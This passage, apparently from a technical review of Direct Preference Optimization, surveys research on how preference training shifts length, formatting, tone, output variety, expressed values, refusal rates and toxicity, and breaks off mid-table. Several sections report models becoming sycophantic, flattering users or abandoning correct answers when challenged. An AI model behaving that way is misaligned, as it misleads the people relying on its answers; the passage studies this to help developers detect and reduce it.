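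The correction brought answers back to nearly the length they had after SFT. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the data, and at a given β the corrected models won about as often as the ordinary ones. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so the extra text in the ordinary models' answers was probably mostly padding. The corrected models trained at β = 0.05 wrote answers as short as those of ordinary models trained at β = 0.5, yet their win rates were close to 20% better on the dialogues and 15% better on the summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model, so a model can change a lot without writing longer answers.

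Another reason DPO is sensitive to length is that it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 500-token answer gains 5 and a 100-token answer gains 1. Some losses avoid this by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these, RRHF and PRO, from around the time of DPO. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead rewrites the likelihoods in the DPO loss to reduce the contribution of verbosity, and reports outputs 10–40% shorter with better performance.

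Dividing by length removes the advantage that long answers get from having more tokens, but it doesn't change the labels. If the longer answer won in 70 pairs out of 100, the loss still favours whatever correlates with length. Park and colleagues' term counteracts the labels, but it penalises a useful paragraph as much as padding of the same length, and someone has to choose α. The OLMo 3 team capped length differences in its chat data at 100 tokens, which shows that the problem was still current in 2025. The cap limits how much the two answers can differ in length, but the chosen answer can still be the longer one in nearly every pair.

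### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to separate from content, because an editor can remove bold text without changing a word. Zhang and colleagues did this for several kinds of formatting and asked judges to compare the two versions. With ties counted as half, an indifferent judge would favour each version 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with a list 76% and the one with emojis 87%. Some of the preference for lists may be sound, since a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow. The preference for emojis is harder to defend, and it did not appear in the study's human labels. In some cases, formatting led GPT-4 to pick the answer with worse content, so a higher score from such a judge may not reflect anything the reader would value.

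A very small share of pairs is enough to teach a model this kind of bias. The same researchers removed all answers with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. This model favoured the version with a list only 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the chosen answer had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same share of added pairs raised it from 57.5% to 88%.

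They also tested what happens when reward models like these label the data for DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The team trained four models on such pairs, each using a different reward model's scores. All four used more bold text and more lists than the original Llama, even the one whose reward model was trained on pairs containing neither. That reward model still slightly favoured bold text, and taking the best and worst of five answers can magnify a slight preference.

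Filtering also discarded much of the data and produced a weaker reward model. Another option is to keep the prompts and give both answers in each pair the same format and a similar length. Features that the two answers share then largely cancel out of the margin. In the example of 100 pairs, training would no longer favour longer or shorter answers.

But a developer can match only the features they have thought of, so training still reinforces others, such as an enthusiastic opening. Matching also makes the two answers in a pair more alike, which may raise the risk of likelihood displacement. And if the pairs never differ in format, the model can't learn from them that a list suits a recipe better than a letter of condolence.

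### Tone and confidence

DPO can change a model's tone within a few dozen updates. In *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a Stanford student project, Breuch and Ferreira (2025) applied SFT to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, then trained it with DPO on altered versions of UltraFeedback. Gemma 3 12B wrote new chosen answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive tone, while the rejected answers stayed the same. After 100 steps, the sycophantic model filled its answers with admiration for the user, and the persuasive one used phrases such as "This is a brilliant starting point". Longer runs produced degenerate text.

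A reward model compared 50 answers from each model with those of the original Qwen, and the win rate was 82% after SFT but 26% after the sycophantic training. However, the chosen and rejected answers came from different models, so they differed in more than tone.

Hedging is harder to measure. The project's closest measure is a calibration score, meant to capture whether a model signals uncertainty on questions it can't answer. Each of the six models is scored by the share of the other models it beats. The score was 0.64 after SFT and 0.16 after DPO on ordinary UltraFeedback. It was 0.32 after DPO on the authoritative version and 0.64 after DPO on the persuasive version.

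Calibration would be expected to drop after ordinary DPO, because the squeezing effect makes a model more confident in tokens that were already likely. But a ranking among six small models doesn't show how much worse the calibration became. The ordinary run also lasted longer and used a β of 0.1, compared with 0.0075 for the altered datasets. Poor calibration also doesn't mean that a model hedges less in its writing.

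### Warmth in place of help

Suppose someone writes that they have just been diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, are scared, and have no insurance to pay for insulin. A reply can be kind and still useless if it never says where to get affordable insulin. Ariel and Laban (2026) call this goal displacement in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They wrote 230 such messages and tested for it in several models, including the pretrained, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 7B.

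In their deletion test, a rater mentally removes every sentence that only comforts or encourages and judges what is left. The reply scores 0 or 1 if the remainder is still a complete answer, 2 if it is noticeably thin, and 3 if almost nothing remains. Replies that average 2 or more across the raters count as displaced. For users who want only comfort, the scale is reversed, so unrequested advice counts as the failure.

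| The user's message contains | Messages | Pretrained | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a practical obstacle and distress | 65 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 13.8% |
| a practical obstacle only | 65 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| neither | 65 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| distress only (unrequested advice) | 35 | 91.4% | 31.4% | 34.3% |

The largest change after DPO is in the first row, where displaced replies fell from 34 to 9. This is a real improvement for the user, because the test doesn't reward pleasant wording. It doesn't penalise warmth either, so the model may be as warm as before. DPO made the model better at giving practical help, but the last row shows no gain in noticing when the user didn't want any.

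Some of the improvement may have little to do with warmth. Ariel and Laban attribute the 13.8% in the third row to the earlier checkpoints' incoherent replies, which disappeared after DPO. If incoherence was equally common in the first row, it would account for about 14 points of the 38-point drop in displacement there. Length may also matter, since a longer reply has more room for a useful step and the comparison doesn't control for length.

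Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored the replies. As a check, the researchers rated 25 replies from each checkpoint, drawn from all four kinds of message. They counted 8 as displaced after SFT and 1 after DPO. The sample is small and deliberately included many replies that GPT-4.1 had marked as displaced, but it supports the direction of the result.

Comparing released checkpoints can't establish what caused the behaviour to change. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the model received a new loss, new prompts, new answers and more training. The chosen answers may have contained more practical advice, in which case SFT on those answers might have had the same effect. Separating these explanations would require running both DPO and SFT from the SFT checkpoint on the same answers, ideally several times each. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a similar fall on the same 65 messages, from 46.2%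 to 12.3%, but that compares its pretrained and finished versions, so it can't confirm that DPO was responsible.

### Variety

A pretrained model asked for the same story ten times will usually write ten quite different ones. After post-training, the stories resemble each other much more. Researchers disagree about how much of the change DPO causes, partly because they measure different things.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares OLMo 3 7B Instruct with Think, the reasoning version, by sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) takes ten answers from OLMo 2 7B, cut to equal length, and measures how improbable each one is under another model when given the other answers as context. It weights the result by how plausible the text is. *Beyond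 Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a story.

| Model | Measure | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | distance in meaning | 38% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | distance in meaning | 62% | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | surprise, AlpacaEval prompts | 32% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | surprise, NoveltyBench prompts | 23% | 12% |
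| OLMo 2 7B | branching factor | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | branching factor | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The first four rows give losses as a share of the pretrained model's variety. For instance, the surprise score on AlpacaEval prompts fell from 0.481 to 0.329 with SFT and then to 0.286 with DPO. SFT usually reduces variety more than DPO does, but the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is an exception. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that DPO had a much stronger effect than SFT on OLMo 2 7B and an earlier OLMo model. Its measures compare a model's output with a body of reference texts, so they may reflect a shift away from the reference style as well as growing similarity between answers.

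The SFT data explains part of the difference between the two OLMo 3 versions. Think learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models and had lost most of its variety before DPO began. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, but further SFT on more varied sources restored some of that variety, so DPO had more to remove. On a few mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that the range of wording generally held steady or grew while the range of meaning shrank, so a test that counts distinct words could miss the loss.

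DPO may mostly strengthen preferences the model already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. The answers were already very similar after SFT, and DPO made them only modestly more similar. The questions that drew the most uniform answers were nearly the same at every stage. Even a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B called time a river in 87% of its metaphors when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help." The squeezing effect fits this pattern.

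A loss of variety doesn't always hurt the user, because some of it can come from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues compared pretrained models with post-trained ones and separated this effect from narrowing among the correct answers. Narrowing among correct answers made up only 38% of the lost variety on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

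The finished OLMo 3 models write less varied stories than the pretrained model, even though stories have no correct answer to converge on. Sixteen stories from the pretrained model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with only about 2.6 for the finished models. A judge model still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The finished models are therefore the better choice for a single story, but may not be for a range of ideas.

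## Changes in the values a model expresses

DPO can reverse a model's stance on a contested question when the chosen answers consistently take the other side. The chosen answers in common preference datasets rarely do this on political questions, so training on these datasets mostly preserves the stances the model learned in SFT. It can still change how readily the model refuses a request or gives in to a user, even when the preference pairs don't appear to be about either.

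### Measuring a stance

Researchers infer a model's values by asking it contested questions and recording which side its answers support. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues drew on PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and people in 75 countries. They selected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. A typical one is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

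Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o assigned each answer a probability of supporting the topic, opposing it or being neutral. These stances are towards the topic itself, so a "yes" to the question above counts as opposing immigration. Averaging the probabilities over all the answers on a topic produced a profile such as 30% support, 60% neutral and 10% opposition.

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements and found 92% agreement with their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. But judges can agree on a label even when its meaning is unclear. On one topic, GPT-4o judged whether answers supported "family and relationship values", which could describe both praise for traditional marriage and acceptance of same-sex couples. Results on abortion and the death penalty are easier to interpret, because it is clear what supporting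 them means.

### Stances after SFT

Bhatia and colleagues trained each of several pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two SFT datasets, WildChat or Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and this experiment used about 256,000 of them. Alpaca contains about 47,000 synthetic examples of following instructions.

Training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. The stances in the data explain the difference, since 72.3% of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets were built to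 teach models to follow instructions, with no particular view of immigration in mind.

Neutral responses can also include refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples. The other 38% were balanced answers. The refusals came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. An SFT dataset can therefore pass on the results of another model's preference training, which makes it harder to tell which method a value originally came from.

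### The value gap in ordinary preference data

The researchers next trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. These are the changes in stance after DPO on UltraFeedback, in percentage points:

| Topic | Support | Neutral | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Immigration | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Climate action | +1 | −10 | +10 |

On each topic, roughly a tenth of the answers stopped being neutral, but the model did not move firmly to one side. If many of the neutral answers were refusals, as they were in WildChat, part of the change may be that the model refused less often. A refusal would seldom have been the preferred answer in UltraFeedback, because helpfulness counted towards the score.

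Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Training time doesn't explain them. Three passes through the pairs in batches of 32 come to about 5,700 updates, compared with about 6,000 for SFT on WildChat, though the DPO learning rate was half as high.

They measured the gap by having GPT-4o give each answer a probability for each of the three stances, then calculating the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities. If the chosen answer scores 70% support, 20% neutral and 10% opposition, and the rejected one 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.14. Two answers that clearly take opposite sides are about 1.4 apart, the maximum. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs had a distance close to zero and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style.

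This distance has no direction, which limits its use for predicting changes in values. If 50 chosen answers support immigration and 50 oppose it, the gap in every pair may be large, but their effects on the model largely cancel. A slight lean in the same direction across thousands of pairs could matter more, just as small differences in length add up. A developer therefore needs to know both how large the gaps are and how consistently they point the same way.

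The finding that preference training causes "minimal to no" drift is also a little too strong. The team tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, on the same UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration during SFT.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

To see what DPO does when the value gap is large, Bhatia and colleagues made their own pairs. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had Qwen 2.5 72B answer each one twice, once as a firm supporter and once as a firm opponent. In one run the supportive answer was always the chosen one, and in another the opposing answer was. The table shows how many percentage points the chosen stance gained in models already trained with SFT on WildChat.

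| Topic | Llama 3B, support chosen | Llama 3B, opposition chosen | Qwen 4B, support chosen | Qwen 4B, opposition chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +84 | +90 | +85 | +62 |
| Death penalty | +30 | +81 | +16 | +50 |
| Immigration | +53 | +46 | +56 | +16 |
| Climate action | +44 | +57 | +37 | +8 |
| Average of all 11 topics | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |

These changes are much larger than those UltraFeedback produced, and they took only about 900 updates. DPO can clearly change a model's stances, so the ordinary datasets must have limited its effect. The value gap may not be the only reason, though, because every synthetic pair concerned one of the tested topics, whereas UltraFeedback also covers unrelated subjects such as cookery and code. An experiment that kept UltraFeedback's mix of subjects and widened only the value gap would separate the two explanations.

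Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the SFT model already favours but shifts the model only partway towards one it doesn't. Their example is the Llama model's stance on immigration. The full results in the appendix show that when the model was trained to oppose immigration, opposition rose by 46 points (0.46), while support fell by 6 points and neutral answers by 40. The main text wrongly describes the 0.46 as a level of support.

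With that corrected, "partway" fairly describes the result on immigration, but not on every topic. On abortion, opposition in the Llama model rose by 90 points, so it must have started at 10% or lower and ended at 90% or higher. Opposition to the death penalty rose by 81 points. Averaged over all topics, the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. The Qwen model fits the conclusion better, because it moved about twice as far towards support.

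### The pull of the starting point

The researchers explain the pull of the SFT model by saying that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But every pair starts with the same weight, whatever the reference probabilities. (They also write that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference, which is the reverse of what the derivation implies.)

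The starting point also matters because DPO changes odds. Suppose a model supports a proposal 90% of the time and opposes it 10%, and training produces a margin $h$ of 2 in favour of the chosen stance. This multiplies the odds of that stance by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

| Chosen stance | Its share before | Its share after |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 90% | 98.5% |
| Opposition | 10% | 45% |

DPO pushes equally hard in both cases. When the model already supports the proposal most of the time, the push makes its support almost unanimous, a gain of only 8.5 points. When the model has to change sides, opposition gains 35 points, but the model still supports the proposal slightly more often than not. A change in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of how hard DPO pushed, and comparing the 53 points for supporting immigration with the 46 for opposing it can't establish which stance was harder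 to teach.

Training the Qwen model on opposition to climate action increased neutral answers more than opposition, even though the synthetic pairs contained no neutral answers. Support for climate action fell by 37 points, while neutral answers rose by 28 and opposition by only 8.

Bhatia and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO and SimPO on the same synthetic data. When the preferred answers supported immigration, DPO raised the Llama model's support by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and PPO not at all. They attribute this to differences in the methods' structure, citing PPO's explicit KL penalty and the target margin in SimPO's loss. But they trained DPO with a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, twenty times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ they used for the other two, which may explain some of the difference.

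The learning rate was also ten times that of OLMo 3's DPO stage, and the run made three passes through the data instead of one. The same pairs would probably have changed the model less under OLMo 3's settings. It is also hard to judge how general the results are, because the appendix lists identical changes on every topic, to two decimal places, for the Llama and Qwen models that started from Alpaca. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the reliable results all come from models that started from WildChat.

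### Safety in OLMo 3 and Gemini

DPO played a larger role in a stage-by-stage test of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter conversational model. Researchers gave the pretrained model and the checkpoints from each later stage 43,960 requests. Each request required a choice between two of 265 values, such as respect for intellectual property or pursuit of a goal. A judge model scored how strongly the answer favoured each value, and the researchers ranked the values by how often they won.

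The ranking changed most in the final SFT stage and in DPO, and least in reinforcement learning, where most of the rewards came from checkable tasks. SFT, which included examples of refusing dangerous requests, moved safety-related values up. DPO then moved them back down and raised values such as goal orientation and sexual freedom.

The 265 changes are not independent of each other. For some values, the answer that favours them most strongly is a refusal, so a model that refuses less will appear to favour many values less. On a second set of requests, designed not to draw refusals, the changes in values were still linked to refusal, but less closely. DPO seems to have shifted OLMo 3 along a general scale from caution to compliance.

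This fits the results on political stances. Whether a chosen answer favours immigration may vary from pair to pair, but most preference datasets favour useful, complete answers, and refusals conflict with that preference. The value gap can therefore be large and consistent for compliance while it is close to zero for immigration.

Training on a dataset can also have the opposite effect to the one its labels suggest. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF marks the safer of two answers as chosen, yet DPO on it made OLMo 3's SFT model less safe, probably because the model would have written something safer than either answer. When a pair contains a harmful answer and a slightly less harmful one, the loss does not prevent the refusal that the model would otherwise have given from becoming less likely. A developer who wants to improve safety should compare the chosen answers with the model's own as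 well as with the rejected ones.

The same series of experiments offers some support for the idea that a model's starting point influences the effect of DPO. DPO on 16,000 of OLMo 3's own preference pairs with the labels reversed moved the model towards safety, and moved it further than the original labels moved it in the opposite direction. SFT had already made the model cautious, so the reversed labels reinforced its existing behaviour.

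Evidence from Gemini suggests that the values a model expresses come mainly from SFT. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version received only Gemini's SFT after pretraining, and the other was the released model, which had also been through the later stages. The tests covered moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly, although the team cautions against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

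Readers who commented on Google DeepMind's post raised two good objections. The comparison includes no scores for the pretrained models, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. It may also show only that Gemini's later safety training was weak. Some of the SFT answers may have come from an earlier Gemini model that had already been through reinforcement learning, in which case SFT would be passing on what that model had learned. The post also doesn't isolate DPO, so it can't show what DPO would do to a model like Gemini.

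Given these cases, it is reasonable to assume by default that SFT sets the values a model expresses when the preference data doesn't consistently favour particular values. This is a poor assumption about refusals, and the rise in Apertus 1.5's charter score suggests it may also be wrong for broader qualities.

### How training on one value shifts others

Training on a dataset that targets a single value can change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this using 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They used four pretrained models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the OLMo 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They first trained each model with SFT on about 20,000 examples from which they had removed anything relevant to the 66 values.

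They then searched six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one answer clearly followed a given value better than the other. For 49 of the values, they found enough to build non-overlapping sets of 4,000 pairs each, or 196,000 pairs in total. Two differences help reconcile this with the low value gaps in *Value Drifts*. Following a value such as honesty differs from taking a side on abortion. The researchers also chose the preferred answer in each pair to suit the value, while in the original datasets the preferred answer may follow a value in some pairs and go against it in others.

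DPO on each set produced 49 versions of every model. To test them, Liu and colleagues wrote scenarios in which two values conflict, and kept 11,188 after filtering. In an invented example, a user asks for an honest opinion of a poem they wrote for a funeral that afternoon, and an honest reply would differ from a kind one. A language model scored how well each response followed a value. Each version's score for that value, between 0 and 1, was the average over all the scenarios involving it.

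Let $a$ be a model's score on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its score afterwards. The generalisation score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose training on honesty raises a model's score on fairness from 0.6 to 0.8. The largest possible gain was 0.4, and the model gained half of that, so $G$ is 0.5. If the score had dropped from 0.6 to 0.3, the model would have lost half of its original score, and $G$ would be −0.5. A $G$ of −1 means the model no longer ever follows the second value.

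Each scenario sets two values against each other, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another. A negative score therefore means that a value has lost priority, but doesn't necessarily mean that the model would ignore it when no other value conflicted with it. Training consistently strengthened the value it targeted.

Liu and colleagues cite other experiments in which training one trait changed others, for better or worse. Training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic, more error-prone and more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Training on any of several beneficial values made models more likely to validate whatever the user said. However, training on particular positive traits has also improved behaviour across a range of unrelated tests.

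Predicting such effects before training would be useful, because testing every combination of values is impractical. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest prediction, that training on one value will strengthen others with similar descriptions. They turned each description into a vector with a standard text-embedding model, ranked all pairs of values by the similarity of their vectors, and compared this ranking with the measured generalisation scores. The correlation was only 0.05, so the descriptions were almost useless for predicting generalisation.

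Their best methods used the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. For one of these methods, the persona vector, the researchers took prompts that each had one answer following a value and one going against it. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction that represents acting on the value. When two values had similar directions, training on one was more likely to strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.45.

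Descriptions probably fail because values with similar wording can call for different behaviour. For example, "respect the user's choices" and "respect the user's health" conflict when someone asks for help with a ten-day fast. When the researchers applied the same text-embedding model to the example answers instead of the descriptions, its predictions improved substantially, although activations still did better. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the examples of how a value is followed, and only part of the advantage of activations over descriptions came from looking inside the network.

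A correlation of 0.45 is still modest. No measure of similarity could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover isn't. For example, honesty training may help fairness more than fairness training helps honesty. Liu and colleagues put the maximum at 0.89. A developer could use the method to decide which side effects to test for first, but would still need to run the tests.

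The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all the models, with an average correlation of 0.84, which suggests that a side effect found in one model is worth looking for in others. The researchers also grouped a larger list of 266 values by their persona vectors and found four clusters, concerned roughly with supporting the user emotionally, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. This grouping matched the measured side effects of training better than did two existing classifications based on descriptions or on theories of human values.

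A model may also hold its values more firmly when the values in its training data fit together well. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B with DPO on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated the model's values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model returned to its values in the next turn. Models trained on values with more similar persona vectors returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values again predicted little.

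### Preference pairs with no visible value content

All the effects so far involve pairs in which a reader could, in principle, see what was at stake. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examines a harder case. In its test, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then challenges the answer without naming an alternative, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The rate of sycophantic agreement is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions and 11 challenges.

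| OLMo 3 7B after SFT, then | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| no further training | 12.5% |
| the official DPO stage | 31.6% |
| DPO on the pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

This behaviour has no obvious source in the data. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The researchers found 11 of these in which the user corrected a fact, and the choice between answers did not depend on giving in to the user in any of the 11. They also used a language model to search the whole dataset for agreement with the user's opinions, which it found in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer accepted a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Judging by their content,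 the pairs should have made the model slightly less sycophantic.

The researchers trace the effect to the two models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, did so only 0.6% of the time. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so it can exaggerate a trait that is more common in the model that wrote the chosen answers, and OLMo 3 ended up far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference losses had an effect at least as strong as DPO's.

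Some individual results fit this account less well. Qwen3 14B was slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, at 5.3% against 6.7%. Yet when Qwen3 14B supplied the chosen answers and Qwen3 4B the rejected ones, OLMo 3's rate rose to 24.5%. OLMo 3 may have learned something else from the larger model's answers. Six of the 11 challenges tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake, so a model that follows instructions better might also change its answer more often.

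However, sycophancy can't be dismissed as a side effect of instruction following. In the OLMo 2 family, the 7-billion-parameter model was more sycophantic than the 32-billion-parameter one. Choosing the smaller model's answers gave a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for choosing the larger model's. The result followed the difference in sycophancy rather than the difference in size, so both explanations are probably partly true.

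When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed this (96.7%). The increase therefore appeared only when the user offered no alternative. The 0.6% after training on reversed labels doesn't show healthy independence, because that model's accuracy on the full set of questions was 39%, compared with 58% for the original labels, and a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

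Removing the pairs responsible proved difficult. The researchers scored each pair by how closely the difference between its two answers matched the change in the model's activations during DPO. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Nor did it help to look for the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage deference. With OLMo 3's settings, these taught the model no more sycophancy than 25,000 pairs picked at random. The effect grew steadily with the amount of data:

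| Random pairs from the two Qwen models | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| none | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

This is what one would expect if each pair contributed a little. Almost every pair may share a slight lean, with no bad examples to find. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* finds that removing examples with undesirable properties from Gemini's SFT data also often works surprisingly poorly. The traits the team studied include negative emotion and confusion about the date.

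Changing where the answers come from works better than filtering. Tulu 3, an earlier open model from Ai2, learned from pairs of answers that came from many models and were judged by GPT-4o. Its rate of sycophantic agreement fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When the researchers kept the prompts but used answers from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend either taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, or having a judge choose among answers from a large pool of models. The first option requires knowing in advance which trait to balance.

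Human preferences could carry hidden values in a similar way, since people from different countries may favour different answers even on neutral subjects. In one small experiment, researchers used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on PRISM conversations that weren't about values or controversies. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs rated by people in a single country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The researchers then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with public opinion in those countries.

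They found no reliable sign that any model had moved towards opinion in its raters' country. All four were closer to American and British opinion, and the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse than the others. The models differed slightly in style. For instance, the model trained on American ratings used more colons, and the one trained on British ratings used more question marks.

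The experiment was too small to rule out the effect. In OLMo 3, 10,000 pairs raised sycophantic agreement by less than two points, even though the same model had written the chosen answer every time. This experiment used 600 pairs, and raters in two countries will often prefer the same answer to a neutral question, so the contrast between the datasets was probably much weaker. A larger set of ratings, or one from groups whose preferences differ more, might still carry opinions that can't be seen in any single pair.

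## Where the change sits inside the network

DPO could make a model less abusive by destroying the parts of the network that produce insults, or by leaving them in place and making the network use them less. If those parts are gone, later fine-tuning on a law firm's contracts won't restore them, because the contracts contain no insults to learn from. If they are intact, the same fine-tuning might accidentally make the network use them more again.

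Most of the evidence supports the second possibility. The evidence about the effects of later training is much weaker, because most of the studies examined models immediately after preference training.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small pretrained model with 24 layers. For each token, a vector called the residual stream runs through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. Part of each addition comes from a block of 4,096 neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP):

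$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how active it is, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The function $g$ keeps large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or zero.

The researchers trained a probe, a single vector that separates toxic from harmless online comments using the model's last layer. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe, many of which made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

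The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered towards toxicity. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. All the weight vectors, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their versions before DPO, where 1 means an identical direction.

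The toxic neurons had become less active because the residual stream reaching them had shifted and no longer matched their key vectors as well. This shift came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, because most neurons have slightly negative activations. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector changes by −1, its contribution to the stream changes by +0.1.

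Lee and colleagues tested whether the model could still produce toxic text after DPO by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's general language quality hardly changed. DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

However, the researchers edited the weights directly and chose the seven neurons for their toxicity, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes a huge number of weights slightly and has no such target. The same edit might also have made the original GPT-2 more toxic, so a return to the old score doesn't prove that the edit exactly reversed what DPO did.

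### A change across half the neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each pretrained model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, without changing the rest of the network. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

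| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | All helpful neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
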